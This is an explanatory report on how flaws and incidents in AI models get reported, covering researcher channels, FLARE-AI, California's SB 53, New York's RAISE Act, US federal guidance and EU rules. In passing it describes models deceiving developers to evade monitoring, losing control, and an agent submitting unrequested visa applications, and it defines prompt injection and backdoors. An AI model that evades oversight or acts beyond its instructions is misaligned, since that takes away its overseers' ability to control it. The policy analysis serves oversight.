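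Reporters and developers also disagree about severity, and developers usually grade submissions themselves against criteria they don't publish. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale. Quartz (2026) listed its four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy it is to discover. The scale suits cyberattacks, but a model that recommends a wrong dose would score very low on it because the error gives nobody a new capability.

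### Coordinators and public databases

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated between software companies since 1988. When it receives a report, it finds out which vendors the fault affects and arranges for them to fix it before anyone publishes the details. But its form covers security vulnerabilities, so a model's dosing error that no attacker could exploit may not qualify.

Public databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database indexes both harms and near-harms, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). Longpre and colleagues describe it as a collection of cases from the news, so it probably contains few failures that the press hasn't covered. The AI Vulnerability Database collects cases that users submit.

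Longpre and colleagues recorded the terms of each channel between July 2025 and January 2026. The table shows seven of the 12 they surveyed.

| Channel | What it takes | Compulsory questions | Accepts anonymous reports | Has a route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | No | No |
| OpenAI security bounty | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | No | Yes |
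| Anthropic vulnerability form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities in Google's systems | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 6 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | Yes | Yes |

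The dosing researcher could send her finding to the two databases and, if one of the models is OpenAI's, to OpenAI's content form. The four vulnerability forms might not accept it. If she wants to notify the developers and also publish, she has to file several reports and work out the timing herself.

### Private notice, time to fix, publication

In software, researchers and vendors have an established way of settling that timing, which they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes as follows:

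1. The person who finds the fault tells the vendor privately, or tells a coordinator if several vendors have the same fault.
2. The vendor confirms the fault and prepares a fix. The finder keeps quiet for an agreed period, typically a few months.
3. The vendor releases the fix. The vendor or coordinator publishes an advisory, often with a number from a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to the same fault.
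4. Users install the fix, and the finder is free to publish.

This arrangement gives the vendor both time and a deadline. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of fixes. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have such a disclosure process, and the US government requires the same of its civilian agencies and IT contractors.

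A diffuse behaviour is hard to handle after it is reported, because the developer may be unable to reproduce it. There is also no clear line between a model's safe state and an exploited one. The developer may change the model on its servers without giving customers a new version number, so outsiders cannot tell whether an old report still applies.

The third step may never happen, because there may be no release that removes the behaviour. In that case, a researcher who promised to keep quiet until the fix would have to keep quiet indefinitely.

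In software, keeping a flaw secret protects users from attackers until they can install the fix. Attackers gain nothing from knowing that a model sometimes gives a child an adult dose, but pharmacies that knew could start asking for the child's weight the same day. Keeping that flaw secret would protect the developer's reputation and leave customers exposed. Publishing a jailbreak, however, could help attackers against every model that shares the weakness.

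So it makes more sense to base how long researchers stay silent on whether someone could exploit the flaw than on whether a fix exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for jailbreaks partly does this. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful replies secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or after a set period, whichever their agreement allowed. Governments and other affected developers could hear about it earlier. Because a set period ends whether or not the developer has a fix, the same rule could work for diffuse behaviours.

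### The proposals of 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 researchers, proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Its main ideas are a standard flaw report, legal protection for outside testers, broader bounties and a coordination centre (summarised in Longpre and Appel, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*).

The standard report would identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. If the flaw lies in the model's replies, it should also include statistics on how often the flaw occurs. The dosing researcher could report three wrong doses in 60,000 questions, but most people who encounter the fault by chance could not give a rate.

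She would also need the legal protection. Developers' terms of service may forbid "automatic data collection", and asking 60,000 questions by hand is impractical, so on a broad reading she may have broken the terms before she found anything. The proposal asks each developer to publish rules for testers and promise not to take legal action against anyone unless there is evidence that they broke those rules. Software companies have long made such promises, which lawyers call safe harbours, and Bugcrowd argues on its blog that without them testers face legal threats and damage to their reputations. A promise from one developer would cover only half of her study, since she also tested another company's model, and it would not necessarily stop that developer from closing her account.

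Longpre and Appel also want developers to replace the shared email address with a reporting tool that lets anonymous reporters exchange messages with the engineers. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd already provide such tools.

The coordination centre would take one report and send it to everyone who needs it, which could include training data suppliers, developers, model hosting sites, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it, so the researcher would not have to negotiate with each company.

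### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers later built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it on July 1, 2026. WIRED published an article about a new public channel for reporting AI the same day. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that the article was about FLARE-AI.

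The tool responds to three problems. Reporting channels are hard to find. They also ask for different information and classify harm differently, so reporting to one company doesn't make reporting to the next any quicker. And because recipients don't normally pass reports on, the person who finds a flaw has to tell every affected company herself. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

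FLARE-AI replaces those forms with a single one in eight steps. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The dosing researcher would answer no to both, so the form would treat her finding as a hazard.

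A reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, supporting files, plans for publication and a session identifier, which helps the developer find the conversation in its logs. Reporters can also leave out their contact details, though a session identifier could still lead the developer to their account.

To design the form, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Reporters wanted few questions and recipients wanted a lot of detail, so most of the fields are optional. Academic advisers pointed out that sycophancy and subtle misinformation can look minor in one conversation and be severe at scale. The form therefore has separate questions about how serious a flaw is for an individual and for society.

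Security researchers also warned that many people might send nearly identical reports, and suggested software to detect them. For a diffuse behaviour, those repeats are much of the evidence, so a recipient should count them and not just delete them.

When the researcher finishes, she can download the report and send it herself, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers. She can also have the tool send it to developers, coordinators and databases that it selects based on her answers, and she can change the selection. The report is in a standard format that software can read, so recipients should be able to load it into their own systems without retyping it. The design also lets developers see the full technical details while public databases receive only what is suitable for publication.

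Reports to CERT/CC go into VINCE, its system for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if action is needed, arrange disclosure with affected developers, vendors and the companies that build the technology into their products. They can also assign the flaw a CVE number. This is the most developed part of the reporting route, but it depends on whether the specialists decide that a flaw belongs in a system built for security.

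Even then, a report might not reach the pharmacies. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or products that depend on another company's API. Their tool also isn't designed for regulators and doesn't format reports for bodies such as the European Union's AI Office.

There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team made changes. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads more people to report flaws or helps developers respond sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions for later research.

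FLARE-AI is in only limited use. It launched as a public demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Otherwise, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

### What developers and lawmakers have adopted

FLARE-AI implements the standard report proposed in 2025, though few organisations accept it so far. Developers have partly adopted the broader bounties. OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety flaws, and Anthropic's Fable 5 programme lets researchers warn other companies, but neither is a general route for reporting harmful behaviour.

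Legal protection seems to have made the least progress. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that testing a model for harmful replies still breaks developers' usage policies. Existing safe harbours may not cover such testing, because the security programmes that offer them often exclude jailbreaks.

Nobody has built the coordination centre, although CERT/CC does some of what it would do. In June 2026, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill for a public version of the central record, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). It would have NIST run a voluntary reporting programme, which the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross compares with the database of software vulnerabilities that NIST already operates.

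The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. Its definition of a flaw is almost word for word the one in Longpre and colleagues' paper, but adds that a flaw need not involve malicious intent or harm, so a dosing error that a researcher found in testing would qualify. The amendment doesn't protect reporters from lawsuits or require developers to respond. It leaves NIST and the groups NIST consults to work out when to make a flaw public.

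### Models with no central operator

Suppose anyone can download the weights of the researcher's second model, and pharmacies run their own copies. One pharmacy might have fine-tuned its copy, and another might still use a version from two years ago.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting for open models has to be independent of the developer. They wrote a policy memo on New York's new AI law for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University and published a summary in October 2026. Because the developer of an open model can't easily observe incidents, Matias and Zhang want reports from every stage between the developer and the user.

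They also object to using the computing power spent on training to decide which models to monitor, as New York's law does. A smaller model can do serious harm if it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They would judge the risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. As evidence that open models need monitoring, they cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm.

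They are also concerned about the quality of reports. There are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and some companies have reasons to avoid reporting them at all. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file and setting strict rules for documenting conflicts of interest. A pharmacy that fine-tuned its own copy of the model, for instance, might be responsible for the fault it is reporting.

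The argument about visibility is convincing, because a developer can't report events it never sees, whatever its duties. Independent reporting would still leave open who acts on the reports. The developer can release corrected weights, and a site such as Hugging Face could put a warning on the download page, but neither can change a copy that a pharmacy has already installed. Each operator has to replace or adjust its own copy. Anyone reporting a flaw in an open model therefore needs to state which release the copy came from, what the operator changed, and whether the flaw also appears in the original. Other operators need that last detail to tell whether the warning applies to them.

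## What must developers report in the United States?

Most of what developers tell the US government about failing models is voluntary. No federal law or regulation requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on US and Chinese efforts to control AI. California has required reports of a small class of very serious events since January 2026, and New York will have similar rules from January 1, 2027. Federal agencies have asked for a wider range of reports without attaching penalties.

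### Who must report in California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires "frontier developers" to report. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The act treats a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of certain risks, and only they face fines.

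SB 53 does not require deployers to report failures. A pharmacy chain that builds a chat assistant on a shared model, for example, is not a frontier developer, because it did not train the model. Fine-tuning its own copy probably would not make it one, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used. The pharmacy may be the only party that can see a failure that appears only with its customers' questions, but the act does not require it to tell the developer.

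The act also doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, though it encourages frontier developers to do so. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law. Matias and Zhang object to New York's computing threshold because a smaller model can do serious harm when it acts as an agent, and their objection applies equally here.

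### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

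"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
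- evading the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Of the four kinds of incident, only deception of the developer can require a report before anyone is harmed. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thief had not yet hurt anyone with them. The act also does not require reports of near misses or flaws, apart from that kind of deception.

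### Deadlines, contents and fines

| What the developer sends | Who must send it | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | 15 days after discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| A warning that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovering this | A suitable authority, such as the police |
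| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing | Cal OES |

Cal OES's reporting form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as critical, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to ask for the model's name or version, the products that use it, or how many people the incident may have affected. For a fault in a shared model, these details would let an official recognise the same failure in a later report. Cal OES can add questions, because the act sets only a minimum.

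A developer can file an amended report if it learns more later, so the initial report doesn't have to explain the cause. The act doesn't define when a developer has "discovered" an incident. The moment of discovery is usually clear after a break-in, but a diffuse behaviour comes to light gradually. OpenAI first counted its model's mentions of goblins months before it found out what caused them. If such a behaviour ever qualified as an incident, the developer and the state could reasonably disagree about when the 15 days began.

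Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use of their models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These risks include a model getting around the developer's oversight. A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before customers can, and officials would otherwise learn little about that period. The act doesn't prescribe how to make an assessment. Cal OES may show the summaries only to staff who need to know what they contain.

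Members of the public can use the same portal as developers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the agency's page on the law, describes submissions from both as confidential, and California's public-records law doesn't apply to the incident reports. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A member of the public also has to explain why an event qualifies, and an outsider will rarely know whether a model deceived its developer. The researcher who found three wrong doses in 60,000 answers has no incident to report, because she found a flaw and nobody was hurt.

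When a frontier developer releases a new model, the act also requires it to publish a way for people to contact the company. This may be more useful to her, although the act doesn't require the company to reply.

The fine for failing to report can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, each fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers that fail to report also break the law, but the clause on fines doesn't cover them.

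A large developer can also be fined for not following its own safety framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company also promised in its framework to report near misses, it could therefore be fined for not reporting them.

### Would harmful flattery count?

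Suppose a developer releases an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, and the model begins to tell people that their delusions are true. If the developer had 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had at the time, a fault that seriously affected one user in a million would affect 500 people, some of whom might injure themselves. Would the developer have to report this to Cal OES?

Nobody has stolen or tampered with the model's weights, so the developer has nothing to report on that ground. The deception ground doesn't apply either, because the model is misleading its users, not its developer. Even if the model flattered people less during safety tests and so escaped notice, that deception would be reportable only if it also demonstrated an increased risk of the kind of catastrophe the act describes.

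Catastrophic harm looks like a more promising ground for reporting, because more than 50 people may have suffered serious injury, but it would probably fail. SB 53 counts only injuries "arising from a single incident", and any injuries here arose in separate conversations over weeks. A lawyer could argue that the release of the update was the single incident, but SB 53, unlike the OECD's definition, has no wording that covers a series of events. Even if that argument succeeded, the model must also have been helping with a weapon, acting without oversight in one of the listed criminal ways, or evading control, and agreeing with a deluded person is none of these.

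The same reasoning excludes the pharmacy's dosing error. A model that gives ten dangerous answers a day across a thousand pharmacies gives 3,650 a year. If one in 50 of those answers seriously injured a child, 73 children would be injured in a year. That is above the act's threshold of 50, but the developer still would not have to report the injuries as a catastrophe.

Loss of control is the closest fit. It has no minimum number of victims, so one injury would be enough, but the act doesn't define the phrase. It could broadly mean that a model persistently does something its developer has tried to prevent, or more narrowly that the model has escaped the people running it, for example by continuing to act after they have tried to stop it.

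The narrow reading seems more likely. The legislature's findings mention loss of control alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, so it is hard to say the company had lost control of it. The broad reading would make almost any injury that followed an unwanted reply a critical safety incident. A prosecutor might still try it after a death, especially if the developer had known about the behaviour and repeatedly failed to remove it.

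Even on the broad reading, the act would require a report only if there was a death or a bodily injury. A developer would not have to report the case of a user who lost his job and savings after a month of encouragement from the model. The 24-hour duty applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so SB 53 would not require a developer's staff to alert anyone if they read a conversation in which a user seemed about to harm himself.

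By January 1, 2027, and each year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list doesn't include "critical safety incident", so any change on flattery would more likely come from new legislation. On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for further AI safety laws, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

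### New York's 72 hours

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the New York law also requires more detailed safety frameworks but is otherwise quite similar to SB 53. If so, a flattering model would probably fall outside the RAISE Act for the same reasons.

When an event does qualify, a developer subject to both laws will have to report it within 72 hours of discovering it to meet New York's deadline. That is enough time to describe what happened but often not to explain why. Anthropic needed much longer to find the cause of its 2025 bugs, as did OpenAI with its goblins. A 72-hour rule works best if officials treat the first report as an alert and expect corrections.

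### The federal demand for immediate disclosure

In late September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The voluntary accord commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but as Delo notes, it doesn't set deadlines for reports or require them to notify regulators.

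On October 4, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Trump had told the government to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", so "SI" usually means AI in federal documents from this period.

Soon afterward, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that, in response, the Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to report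 breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials (Hoefer, 2026).

The Force called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which summarises reporting by Axios. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. But the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the Force's statement named no penalties, and Delo points out that the Force is not a regulator. The demand therefore has little legal weight of its own.

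Companies may still decide that they can't refuse. In June 2026, after the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak, Washington suspended Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer that has seen this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to report an incident before officials hear about it elsewhere. That pressure is strongest for dramatic events, such as an agent breaking into a government website, and weak for a slow increase in a model's flattery that no official would notice.

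Clayton said on October 17 that the Force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He wanted a timely and comprehensive process that would let companies and agencies identify harms, such as AI products hacking government or private websites, and coordinate their response. The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

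By December it had taken some smaller steps. On November 4, Michael promised to publish, within a week or two, all the federal laws and regulations that already apply to AI companies. He said that without a clear framework, "535 legislators" might write a rule that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the Force also gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

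Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software vendor's website, reports that the Force has also urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This would be a partial safe harbour, but a single vendor's post is weak evidence, and urging agencies to be lenient does not guarantee that they will be.

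On November 30, almost two months after the demand for immediate disclosure, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after AI systems escaped their limits, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

### What NIST, the NSA and CISA ask for

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary "key practices" for incidents that occur while a company trains or tests AI agents. Their guidance gives the United States its first official vocabulary for failures caused by the AI system itself.

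According to National Law Review, the guidance uses "SI control incident" for cases where one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but their purpose must be to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The guidance uses "SI control near-miss" for an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

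In a control incident, the AI system itself does the damage, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident someone attacks a computer system or its information. An incident can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's system. A control incident can also happen outside computing, for example when an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without permission.

What developers must report depends mostly on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, because the agencies treat the agent as following instructions even when they came from an attacker. They treat a model with an intentional backdoor, a hidden trigger built in beforehand, the same way.

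The exclusion separates two problems. When an agent exceeds its limits unprompted, the developer needs to examine its training and controls, whereas an attacker tricking the agent is closer to an ordinary security problem that existing channels can handle. But a person reporting an event often can't tell which one occurred. For example, if a pharmacy's AI assistant emails a customer list to a stranger, the pharmacy won't know whether the assistant followed a hidden instruction until someone has searched everything it read beforehand. If the pharmacy waits to find out before choosing a channel, it can't warn other pharmacies during the days when a warning would help them most.

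Products that use the same model can also share a vulnerability to prompt injection. If an attacker finds wording that reliably misleads the model, the same attack may work in all of them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, calls the exclusion a blind spot in the guidance. The company sells security services, but the criticism follows from the definition.

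The guidance asks a company that has had a control incident to make reports in roughly this order:

1. Notify those whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts.
2. Meet any legal duty to report, including to CISA and law enforcement.
3. Voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to two specialist offices, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.
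4. Tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The guidance recommends that voluntary reports focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. It also recommends sharing lessons with model developers and with the companies that supply tests and infrastructure. This suits a shared model better than California's four items, because lessons from a near miss at one company can reach others before anyone is hurt. The guidance sets no deadline for the voluntary reports.

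The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents, especially "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", in CISA's words as quoted by The Vanguard USA. It may also apply to deployers. It is not intended for companies whose websites an agent has entered, an omission the TechRadar article criticises, though those companies should at least receive a notice.

Harmful flattery fits this definition even less well than it fits SB 53. A chatbot that agrees too readily with a user is not taking an action the way an agent does when it sends a payment, and it stays within its task of talking to the user. If a deployer instructed the model not to endorse delusions, a breach would compromise an explicit policy about the quality of its replies, whereas the definition concerns limits on the task and on human oversight.

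NIST may eventually cover such cases elsewhere. MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to revise its main guide to computer security incidents and is considering a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour that may cause harm. Wrong doses and flattery from AI models would fit in that part. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. She also expects the two definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and requests for evidence in lawsuits. A deployer could use them now by asking for a contract term that requires the developer to notify it of any control incident involving the model it buys.

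### What companies tell one another

Developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how the arrangement works. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Forum wants to add other companies.

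The agreement covers three types of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from)
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and keep the sharing within competition law.

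In May 2026, the Forum distinguished this kind of sharing from incident reporting, and it presented the distinction at a NIST workshop the same week. Sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and is meant to prevent harm. An incident report goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and usually because a law requires it. The Forum wants near misses, false alarms and warning signs to be shared voluntarily, and mandatory reporting to be limited to incidents above a clear threshold.

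It gives two main reasons. If telling a competitor about a weakness could create a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less. And if a definition is too broad, officials will receive so many reports that they will miss the important ones. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in a narrow definition, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

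The argument about volume is strong against a rule that counts each bad reply as an incident, since the dosing error would then produce 3,650 reports a year. The argument is much weaker if companies must file one report for each flaw, stating how often it appears and in which versions of the model. A regulator would then need to decide how frequent and how harmful a behaviour has to be before a company must report it. That would be difficult, but SB 53 also depends on numbers that are hard to choose.

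The Forum's agreement could cover a diffuse behaviour such as flattery, because its description of weaknesses includes those that compromise a model's "intended functionality". But its examples are all attacks, and it focuses on the most serious risks distinctive to advanced AI, so it seems unlikely that the companies routinely share information about such behaviour. The Forum says that sharing in the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples or figures. Longpre and colleagues, looking from outside, found little evidence that developers pass on reports to competitors. Both could be right if companies mostly share information on subjects such as biological weapons, which outsiders rarely report on.

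Even if developers successfully exchanged information about a weakness, the exchange would not inform deployers. A pharmacy that relies on a model from one of the six companies would have to wait for its supplier to tell it, and nothing in the Forum's description suggests that members have promised to tell their customers.

### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law requiring developers to report AI incidents. Delo described a bill on incident reporting as stalled. A narrower Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. It would cover a shared model only if the model's developer were such a supplier. Failures such as giving a wrong dose or flattering a user are also not security incidents in the usual sense. The House bill on a national database of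 AI flaws has a broader definition but would keep reporting voluntary.

Three larger bills on supervising advanced AI could also affect reporting. According to Hashim and colleagues, they are the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, and a draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

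Anthropic has been circulating its own draft proposal. According to Politico, as reported by CNA, it would give independent evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any "imminent enumerated risk". The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds that SB 53 also uses, which are 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage of $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so a diffuse behaviour such as flattery would again not be covered.

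Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The November elections may have improved the chances of a reporting law. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours stricter rules on AI, sees signs that large majorities in both parties might support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. His *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding AI rules, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A reporting law could have a better chance than a licensing system because it would require less of companies.

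### Could federal rules replace the state laws?

None of the three supervision bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's, according to CNA. In June, the company said states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. The two positions are consistent only if its own bill counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

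The Justice Department could also challenge state laws in court. A December 2025 executive order told it to set up a task force to do so, and the Attorney General announced one in January 2026. The department has since folded that group into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate its civil lawsuits on AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the new group's stated aims are mostly about misuse of AI by foreign governments and criminals, but they include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". A company that found California's reporting duty burdensome might hope for the task force's help.

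SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. An act of Congress could clearly displace the state's rules, but a statement from the Super Intelligence Force would be a weak basis for pre-emption.

California also lets a developer declare that it will follow a federal standard instead of the state's, if Cal OES has designated that standard. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's, even if it doesn't require reports to California. The key practices of October 16 would be a poor candidate because they set no deadline for their voluntary reports, but a process designed by Michael could qualify if it set a deadline.

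A developer that declared it would meet the federal standard and then failed to do so would be violating California law, even if the standard were voluntary at the federal level. California could fine a large developer for this even if no federal agency could enforce the standard.

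## What must developers report in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act has a broader reporting duty than California's SB 53. A developer may have to report a single injury, whatever kind of failure led to it, even if it happened in a product that another company built on the developer's model.

### Which developers must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires developers ("providers") of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers, and in some cases to national authorities.

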